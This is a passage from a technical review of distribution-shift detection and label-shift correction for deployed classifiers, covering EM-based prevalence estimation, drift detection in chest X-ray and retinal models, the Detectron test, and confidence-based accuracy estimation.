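Suppose the model flags 31% of patients and gives them a 47% probability of disease, and gives the others 2.4%. The prevalence estimate starts at 10%, rises to 16.3%, 21.7%, 25.4% and 27.5%, and approaches 30%. The first new estimate is the average of the original probabilities, which is the correct prevalence under covariate shift. The later steps move away from it because they assume label shift.

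EM finds the label frequencies under which the deployment data are most probable. Alexandari and colleagues proved that this likelihood is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. According to *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), Saerens and colleagues also proposed a test for label shift that compares the likelihood at the estimated frequencies with the likelihood at the old ones. Latinne and colleagues (2001) used the correction to label maps from satellite and aerial data, which raised the share of correct labels by 5.8%.

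EM requires calibrated probabilities. In a calibrated model, for example, half of the patients given a 0.50 probability of illness are ill. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and EM can then do worse than black-box shift estimation. Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate the model on held-out labelled data before running EM. They replace each class score z in the softmax with z/T + b, where T makes all probabilities more or less extreme and b is a separate correction for each class.

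They also changed EM's starting point from the proportion of reference patients who are ill to the model's average probability. If the proportion is 10% but the average probability is 15%, EM starting from 10% finds a shift even when there is none. Starting from 15% avoids this.

In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted the confusion-matrix method for small samples by adding a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1, the value for no shift. This makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, but it also underestimates some real shifts.

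Alexandari and colleagues compared the three methods on photographs and on retinal images showing different stages of diabetic eye disease. For the photographs, they drew strongly uneven class frequencies at random. For the retinal images, they changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% or 90%. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights at the largest sample sizes they tried. The confusion-matrix methods in the table use predicted probabilities, which usually gave lower errors than yes-or-no predictions.

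| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retina, 50% healthy | Retina, 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.197 | 0.057 |
| Confusion matrix | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.434 | 0.026 |
| Regularised weights | 0.0009 | 0.29 | 0.411 | 0.024 |
| EM, recalibrated | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.195 | 0.010 |
| Confusion matrix, recalibrated | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.464 | 0.014 |
| Regularised weights, recalibrated | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.423 | 0.022 |

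Recalibrated EM had the lowest error in all four cases. On CIFAR-10, recalibration reduced EM's error by a factor of about 36 but hardly changed the error of the other two methods. Under a mild shift on CIFAR-100, however, regularised weights had a lower error than EM (0.073 versus 0.088). Correcting the predictions with recalibrated EM raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 percentage points under the strong shift and 0.8 points under a mild one. On the retinal images, the gains were 4.6 and 3.7 points.

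To find out why EM does better, Garg and colleagues gave the maximum-likelihood method only the information in the confusion matrix, and its error rose to about that of black-box shift estimation. The advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores, which hard predictions leave out. In their experiments, maximum likelihood with recalibrated scores had a squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the alternatives, depending on the size of the shift.

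Vaz and colleagues found smaller differences on five other datasets, including spam e-mails and breast cancer records, with 300 labelled cases each. EM was competitive on most of them, but methods that only compare average scores did better on some, such as the bank marketing data. In all these comparisons the researchers created the shift by resampling labelled data, so the label-shift assumption held exactly. The results therefore do not show which method works best when that assumption fails.

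Any correction also adds noise when nothing has changed, so Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the model only after a test has detected a shift.

### Continuous outcomes and approximate label shift

Some models predict a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, instead of a class. The weight w(y) is then a function over all possible values, and the sum in the density ratio becomes an integral:

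q(x)/p(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y|x) dy

The integral averages w over all outcomes compatible with x, so a narrow peak in w hardly affects the inputs, and a small sampling error in the inputs can produce a large false peak in the estimate of w. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, limit this problem by penalising functions that vary too much. They prove that the error shrinks as n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where n is the sample size and ι measures how smooth w is, and that no method can improve on this rate under their assumptions. For ι = 1 the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much when there is a fixed number of classes.

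*Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) studies another continuous outcome, the time until death, which is unknown for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It compares patients with private insurance to those with Medicaid or Medicare, the US public programmes, and takes the shorter survival in the second group as a sign of possible label shift. This is weak evidence because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and older age shortens survival.

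Label shift rarely holds exactly, even when it is a sensible assumption. If a new X-ray machine raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 15% while prevalence stays at 10%, the model flags 21.5% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 16%. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses hospitals with different equipment as its example of "relaxed label shift", in which p(x|y) may change by a small amount ε in each class. The paper questions, based on visual inspection, whether CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 are similar enough to meet this condition. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for the observation that maximum likelihood is robust in practice.

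Other recent work allows larger changes of a particular form. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the change in prevalence vary with chosen features, such as age. The remaining features must keep the same distribution given age and disease. This suits an outbreak that mainly affects children, and EM can still estimate the new frequencies. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets p(x|y) change by a factor h(x) that is the same for every class. The density ratio of a patient's input and label is then h(x)w(y).

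*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses shifts with this product form for both categorical and continuous labels, and extends the EM method to continuous labels. The form includes covariate shift, where w is constant, and label shift, where h is constant. A hospital that assumes only the product form therefore cannot tell from unlabelled data whether a flagged share of 31% means a prevalence of 16% or 30%.

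## Chest X-rays during COVID-19: detected shift and model accuracy

Starting in March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, a typical sign of COVID-19, quickly became common on chest X-rays taken at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Fewer patients came in with other diseases. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether shift detectors would have flagged these changes and whether a diagnostic model became less accurate.

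The dataset contains 239,235 X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. The model is a neural network that gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. It was fine-tuned on 10,000 scans from the first half of 2016. Each shift detector ran an MMD permutation test on one of three representations of the images: 512 features from an autoencoder, the model's 14 outputs, or both together.

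For the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving 30 days between the periods, and moved both periods forward through the records. When a period had too few images, they lengthened it. The combined detector found the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay, but they do not state how long it was. Some delay is unavoidable with this design because, when a change begins, a 30-day sample still contains many images from before it.

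Because the reference period moves, an alarm means that the images changed recently. About three months after a lasting change, both periods contain only the new kind of image, so there is no difference left to detect. To find out whether the images still differ from the training data, a hospital would need a fixed reference sample.

Kore and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with a finding higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The average AUROC over the findings stayed about the same through the first wave, so the detected shift had no visible effect on this measure.

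### Limits of the performance measure

The shift could have affected the model even though its AUROC stayed stable. The AUROC depends only on the distribution of scores among patients with the finding and among those without it, so it does not change under label shift. In the label-shift example in the previous section, the model's probabilities were no longer correct, but its AUROC would have stayed the same. Also, COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the experiment could not measure how often the model missed the new disease.

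Average scores can also obscure larger changes in the scores for individual findings. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some findings changed more.

The labels are another source of uncertainty, because software extracted them from the radiologists' reports and a shift can affect this software as well as the model. Even with hand labelling, the measured accuracy can be wrong if the sample no longer matches the population. Suppose a hospital checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, because 90% of its patients are men. If 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false, the measured rate of false alerts is 9%. If the population then changes to 90% women but the hospital keeps its sampling plan, it still measures 9%, although the true rate is now about 19%. The example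 comes from Kore and colleagues, but they give rates of 9.8% and 23%, which do not follow from their counts.

They also simulated shifts by replacing some of the images with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined detector found a shift when they replaced 5% of the images with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients aged 65 and over. This is partly because older patients already made up 62% of the population, so most of the new images replaced similar ones. Group size is not the only factor, since shifts toward inpatients (57% of the population) were easier to detect than shifts toward outpatients (19%).

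Detection also depended on sample size. With 500 images, the p-value stayed above 0.1 even when images of men replaced half of the sample. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 when they replaced 40%. Since 500 images were enough to detect the shift during the pandemic, the pandemic must have changed the X-rays far more than a large change in the sex ratio would.

### Retinal images: the same shift can help or harm

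Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the performance measure. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They used 130,486 retinal images from California and simulated shifts by restricting the deployment sample to one group of patients or images.

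The table gives the model's accuracy and sensitivity at detecting disease that needs a referral. The last column shows how many training images from each distribution a classifier two-sample test needed to detect the shift in every run, using another 500 images for the test itself.

| Deployment images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Training images for the shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 0.66 | – |
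| Lowest acceptable image quality only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 500 |
| Patients with other eye diseases only | 0.90 | 0.82 | 500 |
| White patients only | 0.95 | 0.54 | 100 |
| Women only | 0.94 | 0.66 | 30,000 (79% of runs) |

A shift to White patients is easy to detect. It slightly raises accuracy, but the model misses 46% of the patients who need a referral, up from 34%. A shift to patients with other eye diseases lowers accuracy, but the model misses fewer cases. A team therefore has to choose a measure and a tolerance before it can call a shift harmful. A shift is harmful here if it lowers the chosen measure by more than the tolerance.

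Koch and colleagues emphasise that sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. The lowest value is for Native American patients, who account for only 261 test images. If 14% of these images show disease that needs a referral, as in the whole test set, the sensitivity estimate is based on about 37 images and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

In their experiments, the classifier test usually had more power than the deep kernel test, the reverse of the ranking on CIFAR-10.1. They suspect this is because researchers have more experience training ordinary classifiers. The kernel test used smaller images, but the classifier test still did better on most shifts when it used images of the same size.

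### Four combinations of shift and performance

An input test can detect a shift or not, and performance can fall or not. All four combinations occur:

| | Performance falls | Performance does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Test detects a shift | Malware classifiers as attackers change their programs | The chest X-ray model in the first COVID-19 wave |
| Test detects no shift | X-ray networks with artificially raised outputs | X-ray networks on unaltered images |

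The malware example comes from Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They compared classifiers that were never retrained, retrained at regular intervals, or retrained only when a detector such as MMD raised an alarm. Retraining after alarms gave much higher accuracy than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than regular retraining and required fewer retrained models. They did not test retraining equally often at random times, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

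The two examples with X-ray networks come from *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), which also constructs a shift that is certain to be harmless. The last layer of the networks computes the outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 internal features. Adding a vector δ to the features of every image does not change the outputs if Wδ = 0. An MMD test on the main components of the features detected all six such shifts, while no output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

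For the opposite case, they changed the features of two other networks by the smallest amount that would raise every output by a fixed value, such as 0.5 or 1. This worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. An MMD test on the outputs detected the change, but one on the features did not. The AUROC stayed the same because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the patients.

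In this example the features changed, but too little for the test to detect. When Badea and colleagues compared unaltered images with each other, the main networks' tests falsely detected a shift in one or two of 30 comparisons, about the expected 5%.

### Same inputs, different accuracy

Suppose a model classifies X-rays as ill or healthy and is right for 90% of the patients in one hospital. In a second hospital, the same images occur equally often, but every label is reversed. The model gives the same outputs there, so it is right for only 10% of the patients. Any test or estimate based on unlabelled data, whether it uses pixels, features or the model's confidence, has the same distribution of results in both hospitals, so it cannot be right about the accuracy in both.

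Completely reversed labels are unrealistic, but much smaller differences cause the same problem. In the clinic example from the previous section, the model flags 31% of patients after either a label shift or a covariate shift. Its accuracy falls from 89% to 87% under the label shift and to 82% under the covariate shift. If the only input is whether a patient is over 75, the unlabelled data are the same in both cases.

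Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the labelled reference distribution and the new input distribution exactly, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the shift determine the new p(y|x) uniquely.

Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that every deployment input could also have occurred in the reference data. The model then has the same chance of being right for a given input as before, and only the frequencies of the inputs change:

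accuracy on Q = E[q(x)/p(x) × 1(model is correct)]

The average E is over labelled reference data, and the last factor is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Under label shift, the weight becomes q(y)/p(y), which the analyst can estimate from the predictions as in the previous section.

Under covariate shift, accuracy can fall by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of inputs. In the clinic example, this distance is 14 percentage points and accuracy falls by 7. If the model is equally accurate on all inputs, even a complete change in their frequencies doesn't affect accuracy. Without the assumption of covariate shift, the size of the input shift no longer limits the fall in accuracy, as in the example of the two hospitals.

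Another option is to assume that the model's confidence still indicates how often it is wrong. Garg and colleagues use labelled reference data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate. They then estimate the error rate in deployment as the share of new inputs below the same threshold. For example, if a model is 90% accurate on the reference data and 10% of those inputs have a confidence below 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 18% of inputs in deployment fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 82%. On image and language benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They would still be wrong in the hospital with reversed labels, where the model is as confident as before.

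Leest and colleagues reproduce the observed shift in labelled reference data and measure the model's performance on the shifted data. The same shift can come from a new population or a data-processing fault, and these can affect performance differently. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally gave better performance estimates.

### How often do input changes explain the loss?

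Researchers need labels from both distributions to find out how common each cause is. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied five tables of US census and traffic data. For each of 169 pairs of training and deployment populations, such as two US states, they split the loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in how labels depend on inputs.

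The division uses a third input distribution S, which is concentrated on inputs that are common in both populations:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

The calculation goes from P to Q in three steps. It first changes the inputs from P to S while keeping the old p(y|x). It then switches to the new p(y|x) while keeping the inputs at S. Finally, it changes the inputs from S to Q. The loss of accuracy in the second step is due to changed labels, and the loss in the other two steps is due to changed inputs.

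| Change of population | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labels given inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
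| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% |

In 87% of the pairs that lost more than 8 points, changes in how labels depend on inputs accounted for more than half of the loss. The article's introduction gives the share of pairs where these changes were the main cause as 80%. For the income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, changes in the inputs accounted for only about 1 of the 10 points lost. But the last row of the table shows that changes in the inputs can cause a large loss on their own.

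These results may not apply to X-rays. Tabular data often lack important variables, such as local living costs, and changes in these variables alter the relation between the recorded inputs and the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect this relation to change less often with images, which contain most of the information needed for the label. For example, a radiologist can see a shadow on the lung in an X-ray, whereas hospital records omit many factors that affect a patient's risk of dying.

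Badea and colleagues applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur, noise and rotation, to chest X-rays and tried to use the size of the detected shift to predict how much each change would worsen the Brier score. For each test, they fitted the prediction on one network and nine kinds of change, then applied it to another network and the remaining kind. Predictions based on the average change in output probabilities had a mean error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always predicting the average worsening. Measures based on internal features did not do significantly better than always predicting the average.

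Increasing the number of feature components from 16 to 256 made the test more sensitive, raising the share of changes detected from 92% to 98%, but it worsened predictions of performance loss based on the average change in the features. The best predictor also depended on the performance metric. For losses in AUROC, predictions from the output probabilities had an error 63% higher than always predicting the average loss, while predictions from an MMD measure on the features had an error 43% lower. Neither of the two main networks reached the study's preset minimum AUROC of 0.75, so these rankings may not hold for better models.

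### Input tests when labels are late

Hospitals often monitor a model with a control chart, which plots a performance measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure leaves its normal range. This works if the true labels arrive soon after the predictions. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023) argues that such charts are unsuitable for breast cancer detection because the labels do not arrive soon enough. When labels are delayed, *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of how to evaluate medical AI, recommends monitoring the inputs and predicted risks and regularly checking the model on newly collected patient data. It also recommends doing this separately for subgroups, since a stable average can hide a change in one of them.

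Kore and colleagues suggest using alarms to decide when to collect labels. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs about 250 labelled patients to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power. Without an alarm, the hospital might not check the model's accuracy until the next annual review.

The objection is that most detected shifts may be harmless, because patient populations always change a little and large samples make even small changes statistically significant. If only one detected shift in ten is harmful, a hospital that labels 250 patients after each alarm labels about 2,500 for each harmful shift it investigates. Labelling 250 randomly chosen patients every month for ten months would require the same number of labels and could also detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

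Input tests therefore reduce the number of labels needed only if alarms are fairly rare and harmful shifts usually change the inputs. An alarm is a good reason to collect labels, but on its own a poor reason to retrain or withdraw a model. The absence of an alarm is not a reason to stop checking the model against labels.

### Proposals and rules for medical AI

Dolin and colleagues want medical monitoring to use tests with stated error rates, and they separate the test for a change in the data from the test for a loss of performance. For a performance measure M, the second test has the hypotheses

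H₀: M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ

H₁: M(before) − M(after) > τ

where τ is the largest loss that is clinically acceptable. In their scheme, a significant change in the data leads to the performance test. If performance has fallen too far, the hospital identifies the affected patients, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model.

Testing in this order can miss a harmful shift, because the scheme reports one only if both tests reject. The first stage includes a test for concept drift, but that test needs labels. If a hospital has no labels and tests only the inputs, a pure concept shift usually won't trigger the performance test. Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels as an open problem.

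They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They also report that FDA guidance emphasises statistically valid monitoring of performance in actual use. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime, and Koch and colleagues propose regular shift tests as one way to do this. After an alarm, the manufacturer would look for the cause, update its assessment of benefits and risks, and correct the device only if necessary. In both accounts, the official requirements concern performance and safety, while the researchers themselves propose testing the inputs.

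The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of problems with medical devices. It has no way to report a covariate shift, because a change in the inputs does not count as an adverse event. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) proposes changing the database so that manufacturers and hospitals can report problems adapting a device to such a shift.

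## The Detectron test: looking only for harmful shift

If a hospital collects labels every time an input test raises an alarm, it will often find that its model is as accurate as before. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a test that should react only when the deployed model may have become unreliable. It needs no labels from deployment and works with samples of 10 to 50 inputs, far fewer than most tests in the previous sections need.

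Models often work beyond their training data, and the test relies on this. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a small network on digits rotated by 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, then tested it on rotations from −25° to 125°. Its accuracy was nearly constant between −5° and 85°. A change from 40° to 50° is a real shift that a general two-sample test would detect with enough images, but it would not harm this model's performance.

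### Training classifiers to disagree

The Detectron retrains copies of the deployed model f and tries to change their answers:

1. Train a classifier g, starting from a copy of f, to fit the labelled training data as well as f does and to contradict f on the deployment inputs.
2. Set aside the inputs on which g contradicts f, and train another classifier on the rest. Stop after five classifiers.
3. Compute the disagreement rate φ, the share of deployment inputs on which at least one classifier contradicted f.
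4. Run steps 1 to 3 on fresh reference samples of the same size, 100 times. Raise an alarm if φ for the deployment sample is above the 95th percentile of these 100 values.

For example, with samples of 20 patients, the classifiers might contradict f on at most 6 reference patients in 95 of the 100 runs. If they contradict it on 11 of the 20 new patients, the test raises an alarm.

In step 1, training minimises the loss

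Σ ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x))

The first sum runs over the training data, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when g gives the true label a high probability. The second sum runs over the deployment sample, and ℓ̃ is the average of −log(probability) over all classes except the one f predicts, so it is low when g spreads its probability over those other classes. With two classes, this trains g to predict the class that f did not.

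The weight λ is 1/(m + 1) for m deployment inputs. With 20 inputs, disagreeing with f on all of them counts for 20/21 as much as fitting one training example, so fitting the training data takes priority. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out reference data falls by more than 5 percentage points.

### Why easy disagreement is a warning

A hospital might use a portable scanner for all its pneumonia patients and no one else. In training data from that hospital, every X-ray with pneumonia would show a shadow on the lung and the scanner's label in the corner, and healthy X-rays would show neither. A classifier that relies on the shadow and one that relies on the label would both be right on all the training images. At a new hospital that uses the portable scanner for everyone, they would disagree on every healthy patient.

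With two classes, exactly one classifier is wrong wherever the two disagree, so their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. The training data give no reason to prefer one to the other. On fresh images from the first hospital, the shadow and the label still occur together, so a classifier that fits the training data can disagree with f only by memorising individual images.

Large networks can do that, and if training goes on long enough, φ reaches 1 on both samples and the test becomes useless. Stopping early prevents this, and the 100 reference runs measure how much disagreement memorising produces. The test therefore doesn't have to split the deployment sample into training and held-out parts, which would be very small if the sample had only ten points. Ginsberg and colleagues call the procedure a permutation test, although it reruns the method on reference samples instead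 of shuffling the two samples together.

The limit on false alarms applies when P equals Q, and it requires plenty of fresh reference data. One experiment had only about 120 fresh reference patients, so samples of 50 overlapped heavily. This overlap makes the reference values of φ vary too little, so the true false-alarm rate may be above 5%.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that f is wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if several models that do well on P disagree more often on Q. By that definition, a shift can be harmful even though f has lost no accuracy. Suppose a new scanner adds a black border to every image, and the border doesn't affect f's predictions. No training image has a border, so g may learn to change its answer whenever one appears, and the test then raises an alarm even though f is as accurate as before.

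The opposite error occurs when the type of model is too simple. If the true boundary between two classes is a curve and f is a straight line, perhaps no other line fits the training data as well. The new classifiers then cannot disagree with f, even on inputs where f is wrong. With a very flexible type of model, they can disagree with f even close to the training data, so more shifts count as harmful.

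### Power with 10 to 50 inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts:

- From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, where their network's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.
- Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes. A model that looks for cancer was 93% accurate on images from the three training hospitals and 81% accurate on images from another hospital, which have higher contrast.
- UCI Heart Disease, with nine features per patient. A model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary had an AUROC of 0.88 there and 0.70 on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

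The table gives the power at the 0.05 level with 10, 20 and 50 deployment inputs, based on 100 random samples of each size. Standard errors are at most 0.05.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 / 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.88 / 1.00 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 |
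| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 0.33 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.82 | 0.13 / 0.32 / 0.64 |
| Classifier test | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.51 / 0.98 |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 0.24 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.09 / 0.12 / 0.27 |
| Black-box shift detection | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.38 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.46 |

For each input, the entropy version averages the class probabilities from f and the new classifiers and computes how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread across the classes. It then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare these values between the two samples. The ordinary ensemble does the same with several copies of the model that differ only in their random starting points.

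On Camelyon17, ten images were enough for the Detectron to detect the shift in 97% of runs, while the best other test detected it in 42%. On CIFAR-10.1, with 10 or 20 images, it did no better than the ordinary ensemble, within the standard errors, but with 50 it did clearly better. The classifier and MMD tests had little chance of detecting shift with so few images. The deep kernel, for instance, needed 1,000 training images from each set to reach the power of 0.744 on CIFAR-10.1 reported earlier. On the heart data, the classifier test caught up with the Detectron at 40 patients, and black-box detection caught up at 100. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), which builds on the Detectron, recommends it mainly for fewer than 100 samples.

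Detecting a fall in accuracy from 87% to 77% with 80% power takes about 80 labelled images. The Detectron reached 92% power with 50 unlabelled images, so it must respond to a change in the images that accompanies the loss of accuracy, rather than to the loss itself. All three shifts were harmful, so the experiments don't measure how often the Detectron raises an alarm about harmless shifts, even though ignoring those is its main selling point.

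The calibration requires up to 500 short training runs, with up to five classifiers in each of 100 rounds. A team can do this before deployment but must repeat it for each sample size and each new version of the model. Every later test takes up to five more runs. For the heart data, training a tree model takes less than five seconds. Large networks require substantial compute, although in one experiment with 100 CIFAR images, ten training batches were enough to separate the two distributions almost perfectly. Ginsberg and colleagues list a shorter running time among their aims for future work.

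### Monitoring without the training data

The Detectron also needs the training data whenever it runs, which can be a problem if the data are private medical records. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called D3M that needs neither the training data nor any retraining once the model is deployed. D3M trains the model with a probability distribution over its last layer's weights instead of a single set of weights. In use, it draws many versions of this layer, measures how often each one disagrees with the average prediction, and takes the highest rate. It raises an alarm if this rate is above a high percentile of the rates on reference samples.

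With 50 inputs, D3M had a power of 0.74 on CIFAR-10.1, 0.99 on Camelyon17 and 0.69 on the heart data, where its results varied widely between repetitions (standard deviation 0.33). Nguyen, Shui and colleagues describe D3M as comparable to the best alternatives, but they ran it at a significance level of 0.10. Their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 0.05, so the comparison favours D3M. The comparison also leaves out the stronger entropy version of the Detectron.

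The researchers did, however, test a harmless shift. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted which patients would die within 14 days, and its performance hardly changed in later six-month periods. D3M raised few alarms on these data, fewer than the other methods. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients in deployment, its performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the shift.

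*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simpler example of harmless change. If a feature is pure noise, shifting it changes the data but should not affect the model's performance. The paper proposes monitoring feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. If the model does not use the noise feature, that feature's attributions stay at zero however much its values change.

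### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A different approach is to estimate the accuracy itself. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues from the previous section, estimates the error rate as the share of deployment inputs with a score below a threshold t. The score can be the probability of the predicted class, and t is the value at which the share of reference inputs scoring below it equals the error rate on those inputs.

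The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. For any threshold,

error rate − share below t = P(wrong and above t) − P(right and below t)

ATC chooses t so that confident mistakes and unsure correct answers cancel out on reference data, which makes the right-hand side zero. It assumes that they still cancel in deployment.

This balance fails when the model is overconfident. Suppose the reference error rate is 8%, and 900 of 1,000 deployment patients resemble the reference data. The model gets 72 of these 900 wrong, and the same number have scores below t. The other 100 patients come from a new scanner, and the model gives each of them a confidence of 0.99 but is right about only half. The true error rate is (72 + 50)/1,000 = 12.2%, while ATC estimates 7.2%, which is below the original 8% even though the model has become worse. The Detectron could still detect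 this shift, because the training images don't determine what to predict for the new scanner.

Garg and colleagues show how their method, ATC, can fail in a simple model with two features, one that determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. They prove that ATC is correct when only this correlation changes, but that it can overestimate accuracy when the range of the first feature shrinks. This can happen, for example, when the shift removes inputs that the classifier was unsure about but got right.

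They measured ATC's errors on many datasets. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Of the two other methods, one uses the model's average confidence as its estimate of accuracy, and the other estimates the model's error rate as the rate at which two separately trained models disagree.

| Shift | ATC | Average confidence | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
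| CIFAR-10, new test set | 2.9 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, new test sets | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 10.3 | 16.1 | 16.6 |
| Objects, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

"New kinds" means a class contains subgroups missing from the training data, such as new breeds in a class of dogs. ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but an average error of 11 or 18 points is too large to tell whether accuracy has fallen by 5 points. ATC's error of 0.8 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets would be small enough.

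*Suitability Filter* (2025) adds a decision rule to the accuracy estimate. It combines several signals that predict whether a model's answer is correct, then runs a non-inferiority test on the estimated accuracy. The null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and rejecting it means the model is suitable for the new data. With very few inputs, the Detectron usually raises no alarm, whereas a non-inferiority test usually fails to approve the model, which is safer for a hospital deciding whether to start using it. But the approval is reliable only if the signals still predict correctness on the new data.

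For gradual shifts, *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) matches each period's inputs to similar ones from the previous period. This chain of matches starts from labelled reference data and gives an estimate of performance and its uncertainty. When the uncertainty is too large, the method selects for labelling the inputs that would reduce it most.

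### From a detectable difference to a limit on accuracy

If a classifier can barely tell reference from deployment data, it seems natural to conclude that accuracy cannot have changed much. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, give the exact relation. If a* is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on equal numbers of reference and deployment inputs, the total variation distance is

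TV(P, Q) = 2(a* − ½)

Under covariate shift, accuracy can fall by at most this distance, which is the limit given in the previous section. If the best classifier gets 55% right, the limit is 10 percentage points.

However, a trained classifier may not be the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, a classifier reached 53.1% accuracy, which suggests a distance of at least about 6 points but sets no upper limit. Accuracy of 50% would be consistent with either no shift or a large shift that the classifier failed to learn. A classifier test that finds no shift therefore can't guarantee that the model is still accurate.

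Even the exact distance is usually too pessimistic. *When to Trust a PFN* expresses the change in accuracy in terms of the density ratio:

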